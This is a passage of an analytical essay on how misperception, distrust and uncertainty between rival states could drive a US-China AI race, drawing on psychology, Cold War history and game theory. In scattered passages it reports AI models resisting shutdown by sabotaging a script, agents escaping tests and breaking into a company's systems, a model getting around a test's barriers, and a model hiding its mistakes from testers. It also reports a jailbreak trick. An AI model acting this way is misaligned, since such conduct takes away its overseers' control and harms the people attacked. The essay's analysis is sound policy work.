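Pomeroy (2025), in *The Damocles Delusion*, argues that a sense of national power makes officials more likely to see a rival as threatening and less ready to give it credit. Psychologists have found that people who feel powerful pay less attention to others and rely more on gut feelings, stereotypes and what they already believe. Pomeroy thinks that feeling their country is powerful affects officials in the same way.

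In his first experiment, in July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbor would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, with a 10 percent chance that the neighbor would eventually use nuclear weapons against their country. Some participants read that their country was much more powerful than the neighbor and that an attack on its nuclear sites had a 90 percent chance of success. The rest read that the two countries were similar in power and that an attack had a 10 percent chance of success. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants whose country was stronger rated the threat about a quarter of a point higher. The difference was larger among people who already believed that other countries often have aggressive intentions toward China.

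Pomeroy ran a longer version with 1,434 adults in the United States in May 2024 and added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbor. Compared with that group, participants whose country was much stronger scored 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale measuring belief that the neighbor had aggressive intentions. They were also more confident in their assessment and scored 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale measuring willingness to attack.

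The effects on perceived threat are small. They are also hard to interpret, because Pomeroy gave the stronger country both more power and a better chance of destroying the nuclear sites. Participants who favored an attack because it would probably work may then have rated the neighbor as more dangerous to justify their choice. Two of his three signs of intuitive thinking, a willingness to take risky military action now and a sense of urgency, have a similar problem. A person who has a 90 percent chance of success for a limited time might arrive at both by careful calculation.

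He also reanalyzed other researchers' 2020 interviews with 245 members of the Russian elite. Those who felt that Russia had grown stronger were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats. This is a correlation, and people could have picked up both beliefs from the same news broadcasts. His third body of evidence is 300 volumes of American government documents from the Cold War, in which words for American strength were more closely associated with words for Soviet, Chinese and Vietcong threats than words for American weakness were. But the strength words included "capable" and "able", which military planners would use in any discussion of a threat.

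Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Pomeroy cites one from 2007 in which people on the stronger side perceived less military threat, and another in which the military balance made no difference to support for aggression. His own finding is therefore a reason to doubt that a comfortable lead in AI will make a government more trusting, but it does not establish that a lead will make the government more suspicious.

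One of his supplementary experiments, on time pressure, may matter more for AI, because officials who believe they are in a race are usually short of time. American participants read about a future crisis over Taiwan, and those who had to answer under time pressure were more likely than the others to call China a serious threat and to think that it had aggressive intentions toward the United States.

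### Malle's objection

Textbooks long explained double standards of this kind with Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett's 1971 proposal that people attribute their own behavior to circumstances and other people's to character. Jervis's account of how officials explain a rival's unwelcome acts seems to follow from this almost automatically. A's officials know about the deadlines and shortages in their own laboratories, but they see only what B's laboratories do.

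In 2006 the psychologist Bertram Malle pooled the results of 173 studies of this idea in a meta-analysis. On average, he found almost no difference between how people explained their own behavior and how they explained other people's. After he corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average difference was zero. For decades, writers had cited a handful of supportive studies and overlooked many contrary ones.

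So we can't assume that A's officials will misjudge B just because they are outsiders. If they explain a neutral country's actions much as they explain their own, something about the rivalry must make them explain B's actions differently.

The average did mask two opposite patterns. People tended to blame bad events on other people's character but on their own circumstances. For good events, they credited their own character and attributed other people's conduct to circumstances. Dulles interpreted Soviet conduct the same way, taking hostile acts as evidence of Moscow's character and friendly ones as signs that it had run into trouble.

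Most people in Malle's studies were explaining the behavior of individuals who were not their enemies. Psychologists who study groups have described a similar habit of excusing one's own group's bad acts and explaining away a disliked group's good ones, but the evidence for it is also mixed. The experiments with Soviet and American acts are closer to the situation of rival governments. Together with Malle's results, they support a narrower claim than the textbook rule. People who already regard another country as an enemy tend to explain its good conduct less generously than their own country's, and they may have no such difficulty with an ally.

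This discounting can also be legitimate. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert describes a basic rule for explaining behavior: if an outside force was strong enough to produce an act, an observer should not infer that the person was disposed to do it. If B's laboratory stops training because its power supply fails, A's officials have learned nothing about B's caution. But they should apply the same rule when B's laboratory skips a test, and ask whether somebody ordered it to meet a deadline. They apply a double standard if they look for outside forces only when B has behaved well.

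### A pause, a policy and an accident

None of these experiments was about AI, so the cases that follow are inferences from them.

B's largest laboratory stops a training run for six weeks and announces that the model had learned to hide its mistakes from testers. An official in A who holds an enemy image can easily find other explanations. The laboratory may have run out of chips, moved the work to a secret site, or invented the problem to get A's laboratories to stop too. These are all possible, and a good analyst would consider them, but she would also work out what else should be true in each case. If the work had moved, another site should be using more electricity, and if chips had run short, the laboratory should be trying to buy some. An official protecting an enemy image skips this step, or switches to another hostile explanation when the evidence for the first isn't there.

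Next, B's government publishes a policy that requires laboratories, before releasing a model, to test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Publishing a policy is easy, so A's officials are right not to take it as proof that anyone will do the tests. But reactive devaluation could also lead them to dismiss the testing methods in the policy because they came from B. A's engineers can check whether a method detects dangerous models by trying it on their own, without trusting B. If they ignore a method that works, A is less safe.

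A's government could measure this bias easily. It could give one group of analysts the policy under B's name, give a second group the same text under the name of an institute in A, and compare their ratings of the method. A large gap would suggest that the name was affecting their technical judgment. The comparison would not show whether B intends to carry out its policy.

Suppose an AI system in state B escapes its test network and damages hospital computers in rival state A. B's government reports the failure within hours and explains how it happened. Malle's pattern suggests that A's officials would attribute the bad event, the accident, to B's character and the good one, the report, to B's circumstances. They might say, for example, that B confessed only because A was about to find out. If they then punish B for the accident and give it no credit for the report, B's officials have less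 reason to report the next accident.

### Hostile or careless

An official who calls a rival's AI program dangerous may mean that the rival is hostile or that it is careless. An enemy image makes it easy to shift from one charge to the other because both are unflattering, but they need different evidence and call for different policies.

To show that B is hostile, A's analysts would need evidence about its aims, such as war plans or a record of breaking into foreign networks. To show that B is careless, they would need to know how its laboratories test their models, how often systems escape control, and what managers do when a test fails. They can learn little about how well B tests its models from its president's speech about national greatness.

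Against a hostile rival, A might strengthen its defenses, threaten retaliation and keep its most useful technology to itself. Some of these steps would backfire against a careless rival. Threats, for example, would not make its engineers more competent and may lead their superiors to demand faster results. Against such a rival, A would be safer if it gave B's engineers tools for testing and containing their models and agreed with B that each would warn the other about accidents. But a hostile and competent government might use some of these tools to make its weapons more reliable. A's officials therefore need to decide which charge they believe before they choose a policy and, if they believe both, which danger is greater.

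The two charges also conflict over how to read good safety work. Evidence that B's laboratories are careful should reduce the fear of an accident, but it may further alarm an official who is worried about an attack, because a government that controls its systems well can aim them well. His alarm is rational if he has separate evidence that B wants to attack. Without such evidence, he sees B as dangerous either way, because he takes sloppy work as proof that B is reckless and careful work as proof that it is formidable.

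The degenerate image in Herrmann's theory might produce a different mistake. Officials in A who see B as powerful but badly run may readily believe that its laboratories are careless, but feel more contempt than fear. They may conclude that B will fall behind through incompetence and that A can safely press its advantage. If the danger is an AI system that escapes B's control, they should fear B's incompetence because it makes an escape more likely.

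### From dangerous AI to the rival's AI

An official who remembers that either country could lose control of an AI system will worry about AI in general, including what his own side is building. An enemy image can narrow that worry to the rival's AI, and either charge is enough to do this.

If A's officials believe that B is hostile, they see B's possession of advanced AI as the danger and their own AI as the protection against it. Testing that delays A's program then seems to increase the risk. If they believe instead that B is careless, they may also decide against delay, reasoning that somebody will build very powerful AI and it had better be the country that takes precautions. In both cases they have stopped asking how likely A is to lose control of its own system.

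A's risk of losing control of its own AI does not depend on B's character. Suppose A's engineers have a 5 percent chance of losing control of a new model if they test it for a year and a 15 percent chance if they test it for three months. B's hostility or carelessness may be a reason to accept the higher risk, but it does not reduce that risk. Officials who say that AI is safe in A's hands and dangerous in B's are ignoring the 15 percent.

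Accidents could reinforce the mistake. When a system escapes in B, A's officials may blame B's recklessness and see no lesson for their own laboratories, yet they may blame a similar escape in A on a faulty setting that an engineer has since corrected. If the two failures had the same technical cause, neither country would have looked for it, even though both had the evidence they needed to find it.

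Researchers could test this by giving officials or engineers in each country the same accident report, varying only the country where the accident happened, and asking how likely a similar failure was in their own laboratories. If their estimates rose less after a rival's accident than after an ally's, the enemy image would be leading them to discount a warning about their own systems.

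## The case that the rival really is dangerous

Officials can unfairly discount a rival's good conduct and still be right that the rival is dangerous. Some governments lie about their weapons, and some would use any advantage to dominate their neighbors.

Suppose state A's officials have read about spirals and delay their largest training run for six months to calm state B, but B is greedy. B's officials will use the six months to catch up. They will also want A to keep believing that the two countries have merely misunderstood each other, so B's diplomats will talk about shared fears, just as sincere diplomats would. A's belief that the conflict is a misunderstanding is then itself a misperception, and B benefits for as long as A holds it. The deterrence model describes this danger.

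A greedy state can gain even more by breaking a treaty that the other side keeps. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it.

### A treaty the Soviet Union broke in secret

President Richard Nixon ended the American program to develop biological weapons in November 1969, and by the end of 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had already given up its own program, proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the treaty until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. As Leitenberg (2014) explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the two governments dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

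A few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev had approved a massive expansion of its own program. Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian organization, ran much of the work. Three ministries had laboratories too, and together they operated 40 to 50 facilities. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) estimate in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* that 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff worked on the program over its 65 years. Factories on standby could have begun making thousands of tons of disease agents within a year of an order. Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* that the stockpiles were for use against the United States and its allies. Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States outside Alaska, so he thinks the targets were in Europe and China.

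Western governments knew little about any of this. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Even so, Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge American intelligence from the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value", according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their book.

The secret came out in late 1989, when the laboratory director Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. Over the next two years, American and British leaders raised the program with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied it existed, though Soviet records prove he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure and promised to shut it down. Russia also agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors, but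 its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed in 2014, and Russian officials now again deny that the program was offensive.

Part of the motive for expanding the Soviet biological weapons program was domestic. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind, and Ovchinnikov apparently saw weapons as the quickest way to get money for it. His colleagues remembered him saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal. A Western analyst who thought the program was part of a plan of conquest could have misunderstood Ovchinnikov's reasons and still been right that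 the program was dangerous.

Many people in the Soviet program believed that the Americans were cheating too. The former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had all heard at KGB briefings that the United States was still developing biological weapons. When a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons buildings in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the truth but may not have passed it down.

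The United States had encouraged the mistake. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent claim that the offensive program was continuing in secret. The National Security Council learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

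Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that the false belief "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). In 2014, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the American deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true if the deception led Soviet officials to make more anthrax in a program they would have kept anyway.

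The Soviet Union broke the treaty for about seventeen years, and governments that trusted it were wrong. But the convention had no inspections, so the episode tests only trust without verification and is little evidence of whether inspectors would have caught the cheating. The case is also famous because the cheating was so extensive, and one such case can't show how often states break their promises. The Soviet officials who distrusted Washington were also wrong, although they had been given false evidence.

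### American arguments for distrusting China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) cite the Soviet record as one precedent in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that China wants international limits on AI because it intends to cheat. American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, they say, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also argue that a general slowdown would help China catch up in advanced models and chips, where it is behind.

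Those who distrust China on AI cite what they describe as its consistent record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They also note that less than four months after Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation in July 2025, the American developer Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in a spying campaign against about thirty organizations, breaking into roughly four of them. And they doubt that inspectors could ever verify compliance with a limit on AI, since the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack without any visible change. They propose keeping chips, software and expertise out of China's hands, which does not require trusting Beijing.

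The paper's argument about cheating is stronger than its argument about China's motives. A country that is losing a race has an honest reason to want it stopped, and it also has a reason to comply with an agreement to stop if cheating would restart a race it expects to lose. The paper's other main precedent, German rearmament after the First World War, does not quite fit either. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to act. Better evidence would not have helped those governments, and less trust would have helped only if they had been ready to enforce the treaty.

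Bill Drexel is more concerned about accidents. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, he argues that AI disasters could come from agents, which are systems that act with little supervision, or from the use of AI in fields such as biotechnology and nuclear command. He cites the precedent of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread out of control and eventually hit Russia as well. He thinks governments can reduce such risks through diplomacy, industry forums and safety culture at home, meaning the habits of the people who build and run the systems. He considers China's "deficient safety culture", which persists despite the government's regulations, the likeliest source of trouble. Countries that buy Chinese AI may import the same habits. Drexel therefore suspects that getting the world to use American AI would do more for safety than a limited agreement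 with Beijing. He also expects a close race with an uncooperative China to lower standards, so he wants the largest possible American lead.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues for a long lead because developers may have to slow down for perhaps six months on the way to superintelligence. A country that is 24 months ahead could do this and still be 18 months ahead. A country that is two months ahead would end up four months behind, so he thinks it would press on regardless. He doubts that a treaty could solve this, because each side could break out quickly and would fear that the other was about to. He admits that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, and bases his case on what it could do with such power and on its record, which includes the mass detention of Uyghurs and the crushing of Hong Kong's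 freedoms.

Anthropic now makes a similar argument in *2028* (2026). The company estimates that American models are at least several months ahead and that tighter chip controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It concedes that a close race would tempt companies in both countries to release models without proper testing. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls, which is a reason to check its figures but not to dismiss them.

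Time gained for safety helps only if developers use it for safety work. A developer's managers may be reluctant to give up six months of a lead that cost billions of dollars, especially if the nearest competitor is another American company. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* also objects, much as Rendall and colleagues do, that talk of a race can help start one. Aschenbrenner could answer that Chinese leaders will notice the value of AI whatever an American essayist writes.

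### Chinese arguments for distrusting the United States

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, set out his view of AI's dangers in an official magazine. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). He did not claim that anyone had used them against China. He also warned that countries with an advantage in AI may invoke national security to restrict technology and "monopolize" standards (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026).

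Chen had reason to worry about the models. Dodge and Hochberg write that an early version of Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws, in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic itself says that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. Chen had the same worry about the American government getting into Chinese infrastructure.

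Chinese officials do not need to guess at hidden American aims either, because influential Americans have published theirs. Drexel calls for "decisive technical superiority over China". Aschenbrenner thinks that a country with superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed measures that he believed would slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the technology commentator Xiang Ligang found it contradictory for Amodei to want China's cooperation in pacing AI while trying to hold China back. None of these Americans speaks for the government, but a planner in Beijing would be unwise to ignore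 them.

The Chinese charge of carelessness also has evidence behind it. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face investigated the attack with an open-weight Chinese model because more tightly restricted American models were less useful, according to NDTV's *Explained*. In September, when reporters asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, President Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. In an article for the same state newspaper, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen Qingrui (2026) quotes this answer as a sign that Washington weighs safety against staying ahead. The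 article's main point is that the winner of a race would still face the risks.

These authors have interests of their own. Chen Yixin runs an intelligence ministry and used his article to call for more Party control over AI. His first concern was that hostile forces would use fake videos and rumors to undermine the Party, which is a danger to China's rulers more than to its neighbors. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concludes in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) that Beijing sees AI safety in terms of rivalry. The same could be said of much of Washington. The two countries hold nearly mirror-image views of each other, but parts of both views are accurate.

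### Does a dishonest government build careless AI?

A government gains something by breaking a trade agreement but nothing by losing control of an AI system, so its broken promises are weak evidence that it will be careless with AI. A state that wanted to dominate its neighbors would need AI that obeyed it. China's leaders, who worry so much about online rumors, also have a strong reason not to want powerful AI systems acting on their own.

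Even Soviet leaders took some precautions when their own safety was at stake. In 1937 a scientist in the biological weapons program accidentally infected himself with plague and traveled to Moscow, where he and two other people died. The Kremlin moved his institute to an island in a distant lake. But this caution had limits, since forty years later the plant at Sverdlovsk was operating inside a large city.

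Dishonesty can also make a program less safe by keeping bad news from the people in charge. Leitenberg found that Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo about biological weapons. If managers of Chinese AI laboratories hid failed tests from the country's leaders, those leaders might sincerely want caution and still not get it. An American company worried about its share price could also hide failures from the US government. To compare the two countries, an analyst would need to know how often laboratories report problems and what happens to the people who report them.

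More direct evidence points to weaker safeguards in China. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, though laboratories may run tests they do not publish. When an American government center used a common trick for getting around models' restrictions, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But this result concerns criminals misusing a model, not a model escaping its developers.

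The evidence on loss of control is more even. A 2024 Chinese government framework warned that future AI might copy itself and seek power, and later versions kept the warning. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Neither statement is evidence of what laboratories do. AI systems from both countries have been involved in incidents. OpenAI's agents reached a real company in July 2026, and a month later Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the barriers of a British government test.

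A shorter list of Chinese accidents could mean that Chinese developers disclose less, or that their models are not yet capable enough to cause such trouble, rather than that they are more careful. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, has suggested that capability is the reason. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the same risks. An American who already distrusts China could reasonably find that alarming. Thorbecke thinks speeding up is the wrong answer for both countries.

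### Racing against a dangerous rival

Dodge and Hochberg recognize that AI systems may resist control. In an experiment they describe, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading, but they also want the United States to go "as quickly as possible". In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds a similar weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan, which depends on AI remaining controllable, and thinks later research on deceptive AI behavior has undermined Aschenbrenner's optimism.

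A dangerous rival can still make haste the lesser risk. Take the earlier example, in which A's risk of losing control is 5 percent after a year of testing and 15 percent after three months. Assume that whichever country finishes first determines the outcome, and let *r* be the chance that B's finishing first leads to disaster for A, through either hostility or carelessness. If B finishes first with probability *b*, and A's own risk is *a*, A's total risk is:

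(1 − *b*) × *a* + *b* × *r*

The table compares three policies, using invented figures for how each affects B's chance of finishing first.

| A's policy | B's chance of finishing first | A's total risk if *r* is 10 percent | A's total risk if *r* is 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for a year | 50 percent | 7.5 percent | 22.5 percent |
| Test for three months | 10 percent | 14.5 percent | 17.5 percent |
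| Test for a year and restrict B's chips | 20 percent | 6 percent | 12 percent |

If B is fairly harmless, A nearly doubles its risk by rushing. Rushing is safer than the year of testing only when *r* is above 27.5 percent, so A's distrust has to be strong as well as justified. It also has to rest on evidence about *r*, and a record of broken trade agreements is weak evidence of how large *r* is.

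The result also depends on how B reacts. If *r* is 40 percent, B speeds up as well, and A's haste reduces B's chance of finishing first only to 40 percent, A's total risk rises to 25 percent, which is higher than if A had tested for the full year. In that case, rushing would be a mistake even if A's officials were right about B.

Restricting chips does best in both columns because it slows B without shortening A's tests. This is the strongest version of the American argument, and it does not require anyone to rush. But the figures hold only if the restrictions work and B does not respond by cutting its own testing. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe smuggling and Chinese buyers who rent restricted chips through cloud services. And if the restrictions frightened B's laboratories into testing less, raising *r* from 10 to 40 percent, A's risk would be 12 percent, compared with 7.5 percent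 if A had left B alone.

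## The case that uncertainty alone is enough

If A's officials knew how dangerous B was, they could work out whether to rush or to test for the full year, but they usually have to guess. On the uncertainty account, guessing is enough to start a race that both countries would rather avoid, even if nobody in A holds an enemy image and nobody in B wants to dominate anyone.

### Why a hunter leaves the stag

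*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag only if every man stays at his post. If one runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. They all prefer stag to rabbit, so no hunter gains by cheating. A hunter may still leave because he suspects that another man can't resist a rabbit, or that another man doubts somebody else. If he says so aloud, the others have more reason to expect him to leave, and so more reason to leave first.

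A state in the same position would most like everybody to disarm. Its second choice is to be armed while the others are not, its third is an arms race, and its last is to be the only one disarmed. Jervis thinks states are worse placed than the hunters, because a government that is content today can't bind its successors, and many of the things it needs for its safety threaten others. Between the world wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may have meant it, but a navy that could protect Britain's shipping could also cut off Japan's.

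In the better-known *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does best by cheating whatever the other does. So if the game is played only once, A would race even if it were certain that B would not. A's doubts about B matter only if A would rather hold back as long as B does too.

### How a small doubt starts a race

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to race or to restrain their AI programs by testing fully before every new training run. These invented numbers show how good each outcome is for A. B has the same preferences with the roles reversed.

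| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **A races** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that A's officials give to B showing restraint. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only when 4*p* is more than *p* + 2, so *p* must be above two-thirds. Even though mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries, A should race unless it thinks B is more than twice as likely to show restraint as to race.

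A's officials think that B is either cautious or reckless. For now, assume that a cautious B would restrain and a reckless B would race. The officials are 70 percent sure that B is cautious, which is just enough for A to restrain. Then B builds a large group of data centers. A's officials think that a cautious state would do this with a probability of 80 percent, since data centers are good for the economy, and that a reckless state certainly would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives their new belief that B is cautious:

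(0.70 × 0.8) / (0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 1.0) = 0.65

That is below two-thirds, so A races. Its officials have made no error of reasoning. They even thought a cautious state would probably have built the data centers.

The next table compares this with other evidence and another way of reading it. The last two rows start from the 0.65 that A's officials reached after reading the build-out fairly.

| What A's officials see | Chance that a cautious B would do it | Chance that a reckless B would do it | Belief that B is cautious | A's choice |
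|---|---|---|---|---|
| B builds data centers | 0.8 | 1.0 | Falls from 0.70 to 0.65 | Race |
| The same build-out, seen through an enemy image | 0.4 | 1.0 | Falls from 0.70 to 0.48 | Race |
| B publishes a safety policy | 0.9 | 0.85 | Rises from 0.65 to 0.664 | Race |
| B pauses training and lets inspectors confirm it | 0.5 | 0.1 | Rises from 0.65 to 0.90 | Restrain |

The enemy image makes A much more suspicious, but A races with or without it. A historian who knew only that A had raced could not tell whether its officials were biased. The published policy has almost no effect because a reckless state would probably publish one too, but the pause has a large effect because such a state would seldom agree to it.

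These results depend on A starting close to the two-thirds line. If its officials had been 80 percent sure of B, the build-out would have lowered their belief only to 76 percent, and A would have continued to restrain itself. A would race only after four such build-outs, each counting as separate evidence. Uncertainty can therefore lead a wavering state to race, but a government that trusts its rival needs much more evidence before it does so.

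How high *p* must be for A to restrain depends on the stakes. Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited, which here means restraining while the rival races, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If that outcome were worth 1 to A instead of 0, restraint would be the better choice whenever *p* was above one-half, so A would still restrain at 0.65. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, surrounded by sea, could wait until an aggressor's aims were clear, but Austria, with strong powers on its borders, could not.

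When American officials debated a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how large a margin of safety the United States had. Opponents thought it could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead. Supporters answered that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". People who think falling behind in AI would be just as final will need strong reasons to accept restraint.

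Fear of losing control of AI works in the other direction. If A's officials decided that a race between the two countries was worth only 1, because hasty work would make an accident likely, the line would again fall to one-half. A's choice would then depend on the bias, because A would restrain if its officials had read the build-out fairly but race if they had seen it through an enemy image.

### What B thinks A will do

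The assumption that a cautious B would show restraint may be wrong. B's officials face the same choice as A's, so they will show restraint only if they are more than two-thirds sure that A will too. They may not be that sure, especially if A has also been building data centers.

A's officials therefore have to multiply two probabilities: that B is cautious, and that a cautious B would trust A enough to restrain itself. Suppose the inspected pause has made them 90 percent sure that B is cautious, but they think there is only a 70 percent chance that a cautious B would restrain itself. The chance that B will restrain itself is then 63 percent, which is too low, so A races. When they were only 70 percent sure that B was cautious, they would have had to be at least 95 percent sure that a cautious B would restrain itself before A would do the same.

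In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), the political scientist Andrew Kydd models states that are unsure of each other's motives and also unsure what the other side believes about their own. A state that sees its rival arm can't tell whether the rival is greedy or is a security seeker that mistakenly fears it. Because greedy states arm too, it is rational for the first state to become more suspicious. Jervis's spiral model relied on officials wrongly assuming that their own peaceful aims are obvious, but Kydd showed that a spiral can start without that mistake.

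The numbers in the example show how much the mistake would add. B was 70 percent sure that A was cautious before it saw A race. If B's officials think that cautious states never race, they will conclude that A is certainly reckless, which is false. If they understand that fear can drive a cautious state to race, and think it would do so half the time, their belief that A is cautious falls to 54 percent. That is a much fairer judgment of A, but 54 percent is still too low for B to restrain itself.

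### When defensive and offensive arms look alike

Jervis also argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether attacking is easier than defending, which political scientists call the *offense-defense balance*. The other is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Together they produce four cases.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
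|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous case. Even security seekers must arm as an aggressor would, and it may pay to strike first. | The dilemma remains but is milder, because a state's arms protect it more than they threaten others. |
| **States can tell them apart** | A security seeker can show what it is by its choice of arms, but attack is still tempting, so states must stay alert. | The safest case. Security seekers can buy defensive arms without alarming anyone. |

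A state can sometimes make itself safer by protecting its rival. Around 1960, some American analysts thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union built missiles that could survive an attack, because Soviet leaders would then have less to fear from waiting. But Jervis noted that a better-protected rival is also harder to coerce and may feel free to cause trouble elsewhere.

It is hard to say which of the four cases fits AI. A model that finds software flaws favors the defense if engineers can repair the flaws before attackers use them, and the offense if they can't. The answer could differ between a bank with a large security staff and a small hospital, and change with each new model.

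Officials also have to guess what future systems will do. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), the political scientist Karl Mueller warns against assuming that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will inevitably dominate the world. His colleague David Frelinger adds that a contest over expectations gives countries many chances to misunderstand each other. If both governments believed that the first to build it would win everything, they would behave as though offense had an overwhelming advantage, whether or not it did.

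Officials can infer little about what a rival wants from the balance of technology. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser therefore treats a state's motives separately and distinguishes security seekers from greedy states. A greedy state may also be afraid. If state A makes a greedy rival, state B, feel safer, it removes fear as a reason for B to expand but leaves greed. A's officials would need to know how much of B's program came from fear to predict what restraint would achieve.

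### Why Washington stopped trying to sort the users

*Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, applies the second of Jervis's variables to AI. Kot uses the term *dual-use distinguishability* for how easily one state can tell another's civilian use of a technology from its military use. Kot argues that this depends on the country that has the technology as well as on the technology itself. Most writers attribute the difficulty of telling the two uses apart to the technology, since the same chip can train a medical model or a weapons model.

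Foreigners find it harder to trust that a company's purpose is civilian if its government can order it to help the army. Trust is also harder when civilian and military industries depend on each other, because a discovery in one soon reaches the other. If two countries had identical data centers, a careful observer would still have more reason to worry about the country whose companies could not refuse the army.

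Kot tests the idea on American export controls. Since the 1990s, the United States had allowed companies to sell dual-use goods to civilian buyers in China while refusing sales that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. That policy works only if officials can tell civilian buyers from military ones. American officials lost confidence that they could do so as China's leaders drew companies and the army closer together, a process that Kot says Xi Jinping's policies furthered. On October 7, 2022, Washington restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China.

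American officials said the rules were meant to hold back China's armed forces, which had used supercomputers to design weapons. The treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, denied any wish to stifle China's economic modernization. One analyst whom Kot quotes thought the rules openly blocked China from becoming "an advanced economic peer". Kot's argument implies that Yellen could be right about the aim and the analyst about the effect, because officials who can't tell civilian buyers from the army will restrict both.

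This is the best evidence that uncertainty has shaped policy toward Chinese AI, but it comes from one country's policy toward one rival, and Kot says it may not apply elsewhere. He also says that his contrast between an American market economy and Chinese state capitalism may be too sharp. Alternatively, Americans may have come to fear China for other reasons, and that fear may have produced both the controls and the belief that every Chinese company served the army. A comparison with a friendly country would help. If Washington sold chips freely to an ally whose civilian and military industries were just as entangled, difficulty in telling civilian users from military ones could not be the whole explanation.

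### Races in which everyone reasons well

Doubt about B's motives pushes A toward a race. Doubt about how far B has got can have the opposite effect.

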